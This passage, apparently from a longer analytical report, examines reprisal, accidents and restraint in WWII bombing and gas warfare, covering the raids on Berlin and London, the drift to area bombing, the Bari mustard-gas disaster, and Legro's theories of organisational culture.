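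The British sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next night. The raid did little damage. Three more followed that month, on the 28th, 30th and 31st. Churchill wrote in his memoirs that the War Cabinet was "much in the mood to hit back", and that nothing disturbed Hitler so much as British anger and determination.

The political scientist George Quester suggested another motive in *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966). He argued that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Germany into attacking London, which would take the pressure off the RAF's airfields. Germany did eventually shift its attacks to London, but Legro finds little direct evidence that Churchill intended this, and Sallagar objected that Fighter Command was not yet in serious trouble. The German air force began its most damaging attacks on fighter bases only on 24 August, the same day as the London raid, so Churchill could hardly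 have decided by the next day to bomb Berlin to relieve them. The theory fits the later raids on Berlin better than the first.

Sallagar largely accepted the British explanation. In his account, ministers naturally assumed that the bombs on London were deliberate, and they believed in retaliating in kind. A government acting on cold calculation would probably have chosen something else, because Berlin was too far away to be a good target for Bomber Command, and Britain stood to lose far more than Germany from an exchange of attacks on capitals.

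Legro suspects that Churchill was looking for an opportunity to bomb Berlin. A dozen aircraft causing four deaths did not resemble a planned assault on a capital. Churchill had also asked about bombing Berlin on 20 July, giving 1 September as a planning date. But he had raised the idea as a reply to attacks on London, and a government has to prepare if it wants to be able to retaliate. The July papers show that he was ready to bomb Berlin, and perhaps keen to, but not that he would have done it if London had been left alone. Legro's broader explanation is that Britain's air force had long believed in this kind of bombing and offered Churchill few other plans.

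David Irving, whom a British court later found to have falsified historical evidence, wrote that Churchill had learned from intercepted signals that Hitler had banned the bombing of London. This would settle the matter if it were true, but nobody has corroborated it, so this report does not count it as evidence.

Overy dates the British breach to May, which makes the argument about August less important. If he is right, the dispute is only about why Britain extended to Berlin a campaign it was already waging elsewhere in Germany. The simplest and best-supported explanation is that the raid of 25 August was a reprisal by a government that had wanted to bomb Germany harder and welcomed a reason to do so.

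### A reprisal planned in June

On 4 September Hitler promised a mass rally hundredfold revenge, saying that if the British attacked German cities, "we will simply rub out theirs". Three days later about 300 German bombers, with 600 fighters, attacked London in the late afternoon, and another 250 bombers followed after dark, aiming at the fires. Sallagar puts the dead in these first two attacks at about a thousand, although other accounts give fewer than half as many. The bombing went on almost every night for two months. Between 7 September and the end of the year, air raids killed 13,596 people in Greater London.

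The German high command had chosen both the method of the attack and the excuse for it before any British bomb fell on Berlin, although Germany called the attack a reprisal for Berlin and many German authors later accepted that description. On 30 June, eight weeks before the first British bombs fell on Berlin, General Jodl wrote a memorandum on how to defeat Britain that listed "periodic terror attacks, proclaimed as reprisals" among the methods. In mid-August a draft order for the invasion proposed a ruthless air attack on London the day before the landing, so that people fleeing the city would block the roads. German propagandists had already manufactured a grievance in May, when they blamed Britain for bombs that German aircraft had dropped on Freiburg.

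However, the existence of a plan did not mean that Hitler had decided to carry it out. He had reserved the decision on terror attacks for himself in his directive of 1 August, and he did not authorise the attack on London until about 30 August, after two British raids on Berlin. He had returned to Berlin on the 29th to take charge of "reprisals". The timing fits the German explanation quite well.

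Sallagar thinks Hitler's real reason for bombing London was to draw the world's attention away from the invasion he had not launched. Hitler had promised to decide by 10 September whether to invade, his air force had not won control of the air, and British newspapers were already mocking him for not coming. The best evidence is a note of a conference on 14 September by Admiral Raeder, head of the navy. Raeder wrote that Germany could avoid losing prestige only by cancelling the invasion at a moment of great success in the air, and that Hitler agreed.

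That conference took place a week after the attack began, so it may show how Hitler decided to use the bombing rather than why he ordered it. Sallagar admits that no record survives of Hitler discussing the decision beforehand. Göring had his own reason for wanting to attack London. He believed that bombing alone could win the war, and by 29 August he was asking his commanders for plans.

The attack on London on 7 September was therefore a planned policy presented as reprisal. The raids on Berlin may have brought it forward by days or weeks, and they certainly made it easier to justify to Germans, but they are unlikely to have caused it. Hitler had ignored three months of raids on the Ruhr while he still hoped for peace with Britain, and he found the raids on Berlin intolerable when that hope was fading.

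Even then, Hitler's orders for London were to attack the docks, power plants and other useful targets. He wanted to save deliberate attacks on residential districts for a final blow, but the distinction made no difference to the people being bombed at night.

### Two ways of counting

Axelrod's Tit for Tat works between players who agree about who did what on the last move, but Britain and Germany disagreed. The British saw the bombs that fell on London on 24 August as the first move and their raid on Berlin as the reply, while the Germans saw the Berlin raid as the first move and their attack of 7 September as the reply. According to Sallagar, German historians who had read the British accounts often left out the August raid on London, and he doubted that this was an oversight.

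The two sides also disagreed about how much retaliation was enough. Portal proposed one raid on a German city for every German raid on a British one, and Churchill wanted to drop a heavy parachute mine on Germany for each one that fell on London. Hitler promised to retaliate a hundredfold, and he treated any British answer as a new offence, so he would never consider the two sides even. But Britain did not keep strictly to one-for-one retaliation, and raided Berlin four times in a week after one small raid on central London.

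### Munich, Coventry and Mannheim

British bombers attacked Munich on the night of 8 November 1940, when Hitler had come to the city to celebrate the anniversary of his failed 1923 coup. They did little damage. Six nights later about 450 German bombers attacked Coventry, destroyed much of its centre and killed about 570 people. Germany announced that the raid was retaliation for Munich.

Hitler was probably angry enough to mean it. But Coventry was a centre of aircraft and vehicle production, and the German air force was already turning from London to manufacturing towns and ports, so it had reason to bomb Coventry even without an insult to avenge. As with the attack on London, the Germans had a military plan and publicly described the raid as revenge. This time the raid followed the insult soon enough for that description to be partly true.

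Britain's response was more clearly a reprisal. On the night of 16 December it sent 134 aircraft to Mannheim, its first deliberate attack on the centre of a German town. The War Cabinet approved the raid as retaliation for Coventry and other bombed cities. The leading crews dropped incendiaries to light up the centre, and those behind them were to aim at the fires. Most of the bombs missed the centre, and 34 people died. Britain later used the same method without waiting for a German raid.

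### The drift to area bombing

British ministers took only some of the steps towards that method as open decisions. Others came through changes in the instructions to Bomber Command, which Sallagar followed from one directive to the next:

| Date | What British bombers could attack in Germany |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Military objectives in the narrowest sense |
| 15 May 1940 | Oil plants, railways and other targets closely related to military ones |
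| 20 June 1940 | Industry with a looser military connection, and forests, with incendiaries |
| 30 October 1940 | Industrial targets picked because they lay in large towns, where raids would affect the most people |
| February 1942 | The morale of civilians, especially industrial workers |

Three of these five rules predate the first bombs on London. Between those three and the last, Britain went from accepting civilian deaths as a side effect of bombing, to choosing targets because attacking them would also kill civilians, to making those deaths the purpose. Officials could present each change as a small adjustment to what crews were already doing.

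Inaccurate bombing was a major reason the limits gave way. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, examined photographs that British crews had taken as they bombed. Of the crews who thought they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Bombers this inaccurate could still hit a city, and the government was unwilling to stop bombing Germany while it had no army on the Continent. Overy describes the same process in all the major bombing campaigns of the war. Air forces became frustrated by their own inaccuracy and losses, politicians wanted visible results, commanders feared losing resources to the other services, and moral limits gradually weakened.

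Portal, by then head of the whole air force, explained the new aim to Churchill in September 1941. He compared it to the bombing of rebellious tribes in the British Empire, which was meant to disrupt "the general activity of a community" until it submitted. He presented it as a way to win the war and did not refer to anything Germany had done.

The directive of February 1942 therefore mainly gave official approval to a practice the military had already drifted into. Anger over the bombing of London and Coventry had made ministers less troubled by German deaths, and many people in Britain thought the Germans deserved to be bombed. But the directive was hardly a reprisal in the sense of an act meant to make the enemy stop. Germany had moved most of its bombers east in the spring of 1941 to invade the Soviet Union, and its large raids on Britain had almost ended.

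### Lübeck and the Baedeker raids

Sir Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command that same February. On the night of 28 March he sent 234 bombers to Lübeck, a Baltic port with some industry. His target was the town itself, which he chose largely because the timbered houses in its old centre would burn well. More than 300 people died.

Hitler ordered retaliation in mid-April. German aircraft bombed Exeter, Bath, Norwich, York and later Canterbury, historic towns of little military importance. The British called the attacks the Baedeker raids, after the tourist guidebooks. The raids killed more than 1,600 people over about two months, including some 400 in Bath over two nights.

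The Baedeker raids came closest to a true reprisal of all the German attacks on Britain in these years. Germany had not been planning to bomb cathedral towns, and it picked them to match the loss of old Lübeck. The raids failed completely to make Britain stop. British bombers began four nights of attacks on Rostock, another old Baltic port, the same night that the raid on Exeter opened the German campaign. At the end of May, Harris sent about a thousand aircraft to Cologne. Germany had most of its bombers in Russia and the Mediterranean, and could no longer threaten enough damage to outweigh what Britain hoped to gain from bombing.

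### How much of the escalation was reprisal?

Reprisal strongly influenced when the limits gave way. The bombing of Rotterdam helped persuade a reluctant British Cabinet to approve the Ruhr raids. Britain then bombed Berlin in response to the bombs on London, and attacked the centre of Mannheim in response to the bombing of Coventry. Each time, the government did something it had been unwilling to do a few days or weeks earlier, and did not return to the old limit.

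The largest steps toward bombing cities, though, would probably have come without reprisals. Britain had reasons to bomb German industry once the front in France was collapsing, and it had reasons to bomb whole towns once it found that its bombers could hit nothing smaller. The German high command had planned terror attacks on Britain before it had anything to avenge. No reprisal in these cases restored the limit it was supposed to enforce. The longest pause in the bombing of Britain came because Hitler wanted his aircraft for the war against Russia.

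This only partly supports the idea that restraint needs a clear limit. "Military targets only" was easier to stretch than "no gas", and British officials stretched it a little at a time in their directives. But Hitler's ban on bombing London was clear, and some of his airmen still broke it because they could not tell where they were in the dark. Bad navigation could not have led them to break a ban on gas in the same way.

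The British moved from bombing factories to bombing workers' houses because their circumstances had changed, not because they had misunderstood the original rule. The Cabinet understood the rule well in 1939, and kept to it while Germany was stronger in the air and France was afraid of retaliation. After June 1940 France was out of the war, and bombing was one of the few ways Britain had left to attack Germany directly. A clearer limit would have made it harder to abandon restraint gradually, but Britain would still have had strong reasons to abandon it.

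## Accidents and mistaken blame: why some incidents ended restraint and others did not

In the first raid on London, in August 1940, German bombers that had lost their way killed four people, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. None of the war's gas accidents started a gas war, even though the worst, at the Italian port of Bari, killed at least 83 people.

### How quickly accidents should end restraint

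Under permanent retaliation, one breach ends restraint for the rest of the war, even if the enemy did not mean it. Suppose that each side has a 2 per cent chance every month of seeming to break the rule by accident. The chance that neither does so in a given month is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. The war in Europe lasted 68 months, so the chance of getting through it without an apparent breach is

0.98¹³⁶ ≈ 0.06

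The 2 per cent is arbitrary, but it isn't high, since it produces fewer than three apparent breaches in the whole war. Restraint still survives only about 6 per cent of the time. It does much better if governments overlook most of the breaches:

| Share of apparent breaches overlooked | Chance that restraint survives 68 months |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Half | 25% |
| Three in four | 51% |
| Nine in ten | 76% |
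| 99 in 100 | 97% |

Accidents have much less effect on the incentive to hold back. The risk that an accident will end restraint has the same effect on this incentive as a slightly shorter war, so the condition from the basic game becomes 0.96 × w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold for w rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. Two governments with good reason to avoid gas could therefore still end up using it because of one stray shell.

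Overlooking breaches is risky, however, because an enemy can attack deliberately and call it a mistake. Suppose a country expects the war to last nine more months after this one, and has a 90 per cent chance of passing off a gas attack as an accident. The attack gains 2 points now. If the enemy sees through the excuse, the country loses 2 points in each later month, or 18 in all. The expected loss is therefore 1.8 points, so the attack is just worth making. A single shell that gains a tenth of a point is not worth the same risk. Governments can therefore overlook small incidents without encouraging deliberate attacks, but not large ones.

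Small incidents can together weaken restraint. French troops used tear-gas grenades and rifle cartridges early in the First World War, according to SIPRI. In October 1914 German guns fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle. A German writer later called this retaliation, although the French apparently noticed nothing unusual. Germany released chlorine at Ypres six months later. French and German writers were still arguing in the 1920s about which country had started gas warfare.

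### Incidents that governments chose to ignore

In the first known gas incident between armies in the Second World War, within weeks of its start, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas on German soldiers, killing some and injuring others, Legro writes. Germany had an excuse to respond, since its promise to Britain that month left it free to act as it chose if the enemy broke the Geneva Protocol. But the German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. Legro thinks the officers were more hopeful than shrewd. General Ochsner of the chemical troops later called the finding "a great relief to us". When the Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, General Halder stopped it, apparently because he feared that publicity could lead to a gas war.

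In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five field reports that Soviet forces had used gas, one involving a bomber, two artillery and two armoured vehicles. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds, so the military conceded that Soviet forces had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb. It found too little "objective" evidence for the rest and let the matter go.

In both cases Germany was advancing quickly with ordinary weapons, and gas would have slowed it down, so German officers had good reason to accept an innocent explanation whether or not they feared reprisals. There would be stronger evidence that fear of reprisals restrained them if they had done the same while losing a battle that gas could have helped them win.

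A German mistake had no worse consequences, as far as anyone knows. According to SIPRI, German military authorities reportedly said in May 1942, the month of Churchill's first public warning about gas, that their own forces had once used gas in error.

British officials were just as reluctant to find violations. Late in 1940 the War Office heard from the Middle East that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, which British-led forces were about to invade. The British commander there wanted to threaten retaliation, but the War Office refused. It doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and thought that protesting without acting might show Germany that Britain feared a gas war. It told the commander that if Italy did use gas, "publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact".

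By mid-1942 Britain had reports that left little doubt Japan was using gas in China. The army preferred to ignore them, because retaliation might lead to Japanese gas attacks on India, which was poorly protected. According to Legro, the Chiefs of Staff still would not accept the evidence in June 1944, when India was no longer in danger. They had also objected to Churchill's 1942 pledge to Stalin, arguing that it might start a gas war at once and that Britain could not check Soviet claims.

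### Bari, December 1943

The most serious accident resulted from the Allies' preparations to retaliate. Allied intelligence officers feared that Germany would use gas against the landings on the Italian mainland, so the Americans shipped in gas to respond with. The army's official history, *The Chemical Warfare Service*, says they did so "too soon". Troops later found no clear sign that Germany had planned to use gas there.

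The American ship *John Harvey* reached Bari on 28 November with 2,000 mustard gas bombs of 100 pounds each. The port was crowded, and because the cargo was secret, the ship got no priority for unloading. It was still waiting on the evening of 2 December, when German bombers attacked. According to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), no bomb hit the *John Harvey*, but burning debris from another ship set it on fire and it blew up, killing everyone aboard. Mustard gas mixed with the smoke and with the oil on the water, where many sailors were swimming.

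Some people in authority knew about the gas almost immediately. A Royal Navy signal of 3 December reported that a lost ship had carried mustard gas bombs and that many men had blisters. Ghost Bombers' *The attack on Bari, 2 December 1943* prints it beside the next day's Allied communiqué, which mentioned only damage and casualties. The signal put the cargo at 540 tons, more than five times the weight of 2,000 such bombs, so even well-informed officers had the details wrong. An American soldier whose letter appears in American Heritage's *The Bari Raid* (2025) remembered being ordered downstairs with his gas mask at about midnight on the night of the raid.

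The hospitals did not get this information, and their staff left injured men in clothes soaked with oil and mustard gas. Lieutenant Colonel Stewart Alexander, an American expert on chemical casualties, landed at Bari five days after the raid, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and confirmed the cause.

At first, people at Bari thought the Germans had dropped the gas, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. They changed their minds when a bomb casing recovered from the harbour bed turned out to have American markings. The mistake could have been dangerous, because Roosevelt had publicly promised that June to retaliate at once if any Axis power used gas. But Allied commanders could find out what the *John Harvey* had been carrying. They would have had much more trouble finding out the truth if the gas had come from an enemy depot.

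Published death tolls for Bari differ partly because they cover different people and periods:

| Source | Gas casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Military Health System | 628 military and merchant seamen | 69 from gas in the first two weeks |
| Naval History and Heritage Command | At least 628 patients and medical staff | At least 83 from gas by the end of the month |
| Naval Historical Society of Australia | 617 service personnel and merchant seamen | About 100 from gas |
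| Legro | No figure | About 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, "many" from contaminated air and water |

The first two rows agree well, since some patients died after the first fortnight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-035-2* gives the figure of 83, which means about 13 per cent of the known gas casualties died. By SIPRI's figures, the rate was about 2 per cent among British troops gassed with mustard in the First World War. The long delay in washing and treating the men at Bari probably explains much of the difference.

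Legro's figure of 1,000 covers everyone who died in the raid, including those killed by bombs, burning fuel and exploding ammunition ships. It may also include the injured, because the Military Health System gives about 1,000 as a conservative estimate of civilian casualties, a term that normally covers both the dead and the injured. Nobody counted the civilians harmed by the gas. Many fled the city, and some probably died without treatment, so the true death toll from gas was higher than 83, but no source shows how much higher.

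### A cloud at Anzio and two accidents in Germany

The gas at Bari hurt the side that owned it, but at Anzio, south of Rome, Allied gas drifted towards the enemy. According to Legro, a German shell hit an Allied depot that held chemical munitions and released a cloud that moved towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that this was an accident, and the German believed him.

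The Anzio story is plausible and would be the best wartime example of a message preventing escalation, but the evidence for it is weak. Legro dates the incident to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until 22 January 1944, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Shingle*. His source is Lord Ritchie-Calder, who directed political warfare at the British Foreign Office and told the story in a 1968 book. Legro does not say how Ritchie-Calder knew of it. The American official history confirms that German attacks destroyed many ammunition dumps at Anzio that January, but it does not mention gas there, although it does discuss Bari.

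A similar accident inside Germany briefly led to a false accusation. After a heavy raid on Darmstadt, a Stockholm newspaper reported that explosions had burst tanks of chlorine and other poison gases at chemical plants, and that the gas had caused more casualties than the bombs. According to Time, German authorities told the population that the Americans had dropped gas bombs, but withdrew the story several days later. Time was summarizing a foreign newspaper's report from an enemy country, so the details may be wrong. If the account is broadly right, Germany chose to give up a popular grievance that it could have used to justify gas attacks.

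The depot accident of 18 April 1945 contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres. Hitler afterwards refused to tell the Allies where Germany's gas was. The German high command feared that the Allies would use the accident as an excuse to start a gas war, but they did not.

### The *Athenia* and Freiburg

An accident at sea helped to end restraint. On the first evening of the war with Britain, a German submarine commanded by Lieutenant Lemp sank the liner *Athenia*. Lemp claimed that he had taken it for an armed ship and that it was zigzagging without lights. Legro says that it was neither zigzagging nor unlit. The evening was clear, and the submarine came close enough for its crew to see the lifeboats. Hitler and his naval chief were convinced that no German submarine was responsible, and learned otherwise only when Lemp returned at the end of the month. Germany continued to deny responsibility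 throughout the war.

Britain believed the sinking was deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the submarine rules. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack merchant ships freely. By 22 September, a German naval staff officer was proposing "silent approval" for attacks on darkened ships, provided that captains logged that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Admiral Dönitz, who led the submarine force, later testified that nobody had forwarded the proposal, but one of his biographers says it was official policy. Either way, at least one officer understood that tolerating accidents could make it possible to disguise deliberate attacks.

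A false accusation need not lead to escalation. On 10 May 1940, German aircraft on their way to bomb a French airfield got lost and bombed Freiburg, a German city near the French border, killing 57 people. German propaganda blamed the Allies and threatened fivefold revenge on British or French towns. Germany did not carry out the threat, and for months it did not retaliate even for real British raids. It had a grievance from the first day of the western campaign, but it did not yet want to bomb cities in revenge.

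### Legro's four theories

Why did some incidents lead to escalation and others not? Legro tested four explanations on submarine warfare, bombing and gas:

- *Friction* is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion and bad luck of war. Unintended escalation should be most likely when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- *The security dilemma* arises when steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Escalation should be likely when a weapon rewards surprise, or when a side may lose it by waiting.
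- *Standard organisation theory* treats armed services as much alike. They want autonomy and prefer to attack, so they should escalate with any weapon they have routines for using.
- *Organisational culture* means an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service should treat an incident as an attack if the weapon suits its way of fighting, and as an accident if it does not.

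The table below gives Legro's coding, in which "yes" means that a theory predicted an accident or unintended escalation:

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Organisational culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks another, the *Oxley*, by mistake | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine meets the German liner *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
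| German submarine meets the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany and bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Organisational culture correctly predicts all seven cases. Standard organisation theory correctly predicts three, while friction and the security dilemma each correctly predict two of the six cases they address.

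The submarine cases illustrate the idea best. German submariners, who had trained to attack merchant shipping, sank a passenger liner in their first accident. British submariners had trained to attack warships and other submarines, and the first vessel they sank by accident was one of their own submarines. In December 1939 a British submarine met the *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop for a search, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine away.

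On bombing, Legro writes that the British air force had long believed in attacking the enemy's morale, while the German air force mainly expected to support the army. Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the British air force after the First World War, rated bombing's effect on morale at twenty times its material effect and reportedly kept only officers who agreed with him. Legro argues that this difference between the air forces explains why Britain treated a small accidental raid on London as a reason to end restraint, while Germany had ignored British raids that May.

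Neither the British nor the German armed forces liked gas. British officers associated it with interfering civilian chemists and technical specialists, whom they looked down on. The German army relied on speed and let junior commanders make many decisions, but gas was cumbersome and needed central control. In 1942 Sir Hugh Dowding, who had commanded Britain's fighters in 1940, recommended mustard gas attacks on Germany in a draft article, and the Chiefs of Staff made him remove the recommendation.

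### How convincing is the cultural explanation?

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven cases from two countries in one war, and Legro decided both what each culture was and what each theory predicted. He scores the security dilemma as wrong in two gas cases because he took it to predict escalation, given that surprise favoured the attacker. But he concedes in a footnote that gas was not a use-it-or-lose-it weapon. If he had taken the theory to predict restraint for that reason, it would have been right in four of six cases.

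Legro (1996), in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, defends the choice of cases as "least likely" ones. Most scholars would expect military advantage to matter more than a service's culture in wartime, so evidence for culture should count for more. That argument works only if military advantage and culture favor different choices, and in the gas cases they mostly favored the same one.

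A culture is also hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Legro uses doctrine, plans and memoirs, which is better than inferring that the British disliked gas because they did not use it. But he also counts the army's neglect of gas as evidence of its culture, and that neglect is part of the behaviour in question. The historian Edward Spiers, whom Schmidt quotes, thinks that "lack of preparedness was a principal reason" why the major powers did not use chemical or biological weapons on each other. Legro could answer that they were unprepared because their officers disliked gas, which would make the two accounts difficult to tell apart.

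Historians also disagree about the military cultures themselves. Williamson Murray, whom Legro cites as a dissenter, argues that the German air force did emphasise strategic bombing. If Murray is right, Germany's restraint in May 1940 needs another explanation, and Hitler's hope of peace with Britain is an obvious one. Legro accepts that this hope explains part of the restraint. Sir John Dill's proposal in June 1940 to use gas first also fits Legro's theory poorly, because Dill was head of the British Army, which supposedly disliked gas. His colleagues' objections to the proposal fit the theory better.

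Legro's best evidence is where behaviour stayed the same after military interests changed. The chiefs' refusal to accept the reports about Japan in June 1944 fits this description only partly. India was safe by then, but Allied troops had landed in Normandy that month, and the chiefs still had good reason to avoid a gas war that might spread to Europe. The British navy's neglect of submarines is stronger evidence. Until the late 1930s the navy expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping, yet it did not seriously consider a submarine blockade.

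Culture probably affected which mistakes servicemen made and which explanations their commanders preferred, but military interest explains the gas incidents nearly as well with fewer assumptions. Both explanations also make tolerance of mistakes look less like a separate condition for restraint. Governments forgave gas accidents largely because they already wanted to avoid a gas war. A government that wanted one could have used the incident at Jasło as a pretext in the first month of the war.

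### Silence and messages to the enemy

Keeping an incident secret gave a government time to find out what had happened before the public demanded revenge, as Halder's silence over Jasło did. The Americans kept Bari secret for a different reason. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, they feared that Germany would learn that the Allies had brought gas to Italy and would use its own. Churchill was particularly insistent on silence because he thought publicity would give Germany a propaganda victory.

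The secrecy at Bari probably caused deaths, since more of the injured, especially civilians, might have sought proper treatment if they had known about the mustard gas. It ended in February 1944, when the American Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted the accident. An Allied statement prepared for the admission called it "a calculated risk" and repeated that the Allies would use gas only in retaliation. If Germany had found out about the gas while the Allies were still denying it, the cover-up could easily have looked like preparation for a first strike.

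Direct explanations to the enemy were rarer. In July 1941 the Soviet Union announced that it had captured a German gas warfare manual and said Germany was about to use gas. Germany's official news agency quickly replied that the manual was an ordinary training guide, which the Geneva Protocol allowed. A German statement added that Germany would respond if the Soviet Union used the manual as an excuse to begin a gas war. The reply was both a reassurance and a threat, like the pledges of 1939.

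Saying that a gas release was an accident proves little, because an enemy planning a gas attack would say the same about the first cloud. If the Anzio story is true, the German commander could check the explanation by waiting a few hours to see whether more gas or an assault followed. Germany could have told Britain that the bombs on London in August 1940 were a mistake, but Legro mentions no such message, though Hitler was angry enough to send the crews to the infantry. After Warsaw and Rotterdam, the British government would have had little reason to believe such a message.

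## Explanations other than fear of reprisal

Governments forgave gas accidents largely because they already wanted to avoid a gas war, but fear of reprisal is only one possible reason. Historians have also argued that gas was of little use, that armies were short of it when it might have helped, that a taboo set it apart from other weapons, and that Hitler and Roosevelt personally loathed it.

### Was gas worth using?

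In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a 2020 essay on his blog ACOUP, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that gas was less useful to an army than the high explosive it could fire instead. A modern mask and suit protect a soldier against gas and together cost less than a rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. An army attacking in the open would also need tons of gas. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, close to ideal conditions for an attacker, and killed 12 people. Finally, some gases linger, and an army that relies on speed does not want to contaminate ground it is about to cross.

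Devereaux thinks gas is still useful when two weak armies fight from fixed positions and cannot afford good protection, as in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

Much of the wartime evidence supports him. Germany's early campaigns depended on speed. The British planners of July 1944 thought ordinary bombing more effective than gas, and Admiral King thought gas no better than high explosive. American doubts went back to the First World War, when, according to *The Chemical Warfare Service*, one corps operations officer demanded written assurance that gas supporting an attack in the Argonne would cause no casualties on his own side.

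But these drawbacks matter more to an attacker than to a defender, and Germany was defending from 1943. The same official history judges that gas would then have been "decidedly to Germany's advantage", especially on the coast. It adds that General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the Normandy landings, believed a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive. General Ochsner also thought gas would have helped the defence, though as head of Germany's chemical troops he had professional reasons to favour it. Bradley may have exaggerated, since his troops had masks and treated clothing, but protective equipment would have slowed them as they landed under fire.

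Ethiopia and China only partly fit Devereaux's argument. Gas worked there because the victims had almost no protection. But Devereaux also holds that a strong army does not need gas to beat a weak one, and Italy used it despite being far better armed than Ethiopia. In 1940, Dill and Churchill wanted to use gas because they expected it to work on a crowded beach, so the British plans don't suggest that leaders thought it useless.

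Devereaux doubts that any government in such a desperate war would have held back a weapon it believed could win. He cannot imagine scruple or fear of escalation stopping Stalin when the Germans were outside Moscow. But whether gas could win depended partly on whether the enemy would retaliate with it. When Churchill offered Stalin mustard gas in 1942, Stalin asked for decontamination chemicals instead, so he may well have doubted that his army could endure an exchange. Even if gas was useful against an enemy unable to retaliate, retaliation could have left the side that used it first worse off. Explaining restraint partly by that risk is therefore an appeal to deterrence.

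### Göring's horses

A remark attributed to Hermann Göring shows how easily the two explanations overlap. When asked after his capture why Germany had not used nerve gas in Normandy, he supposedly said the reason was horses, because nobody had designed a gas mask that a horse would tolerate. The story circulates mostly at second or third hand (the blogger coolbert (2016) took it from Wikipedia), so its exact wording is not very reliable.

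If Göring did say this, he could have meant that German gas would have hampered Germany's own horses, which would be an argument about usefulness. Or he could have meant that Allied gas would have killed the horses and left the army unable to move its guns and supplies, in which case he was describing fear of reprisal.

The second reading fits Normandy better. German gas would have fallen mainly on the beaches and the ships offshore, while most of the German horses were inland, where Allied aircraft could reach them. The Allied armies moved by truck, so an exchange of gas would have hurt German transport much more than theirs. If the Allies had had no gas, the lack of horse masks would have been a nuisance at most.

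Göring had commanded the air force that lost control of the air, so he also had a reason to talk about horses, which were the army's responsibility, rather than Allied air power.

### Short of gas at the right moment

Early in the war Germany had little gas and few gas troops, according to *The Chemical Warfare Service*. By 1944 it had enough gas to defend itself, but its transport and communications were close to collapse. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) adds that many of the newest German agents were not in deliverable form when the war began. A growing shortage of raw materials then gave Germany another reason to neglect gas.

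Other countries had their own shortages. Japan could not get enough food to its soldiers in New Guinea, so it could hardly have kept them supplied with gas. The United States made plenty of gas but kept most of it at home. From the autumn of 1943 its air forces in Europe had enough gas bombs for 14 days, and American forces in the southwest Pacific had enough for only five.

The Allies did not know how unready Germany was. In March 1943 the U.S. War Department told its troops that the Germans were "known to be well prepared for this type of combat". Two months later Ambros reported the German shortages to Hitler.

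Germany needed so much gas because its planners expected the enemy to retaliate. A country can attack with a small stock if its victim cannot retaliate. Italy dropped 330 tons on Ethiopia, little more than 1 per cent of what the Germans thought five months of retaliation would use up. Germany had enough gas to use once, even though it may well have had too little to fight a gas war in 1943. Its shortages therefore restrained it mainly because it expected retaliation.

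Materials were scarce in Germany, but the government could have given gas a larger share of them if it had valued gas more. Limited means also do not always stop a government that wants to act. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray gas on its beaches even though it had very little equipment, and it began bombing the Ruhr even though its crews could rarely find their targets.

### Why people singled out gas

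The political scientist Richard Price thinks that usefulness and deterrence do not fully explain the restraint on gas. In the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, which draws on his book about the chemical weapons taboo, he traces the special status of gas to an accident of timing. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gases, and the ban was easy to accept because no army yet relied on such shells.

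When gas appeared, people argued about whether anyone should use it at all, even on soldiers, but they condemned high explosive only for certain uses, such as attacks on civilians. Between the wars the public dreaded gas attacks on cities. Price argues that because such attacks almost never happened, people never got used to gas as they did to ordinary bombing.

Not everyone shared this dread. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

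Price's account does help to explain a distinction that is hard to defend on grounds of cruelty. As Legro points out, the Allies accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Japan had little means of retaliating, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against caves. (It was his job to promote it.)

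A general stigma cannot explain why the limit on gas outlasted the limits on bombing and submarine warfare, because, as Legro notes, people between the wars condemned all three as inhumane. Price's distinction between forbidding a weapon outright and forbidding only some of its uses is more helpful. British officials could move gradually from bombing factories to bombing houses, but they had no accepted use of gas to start from. This explanation is close to Schelling's argument for clear limits, and it would hold even if no official felt revulsion at gas.

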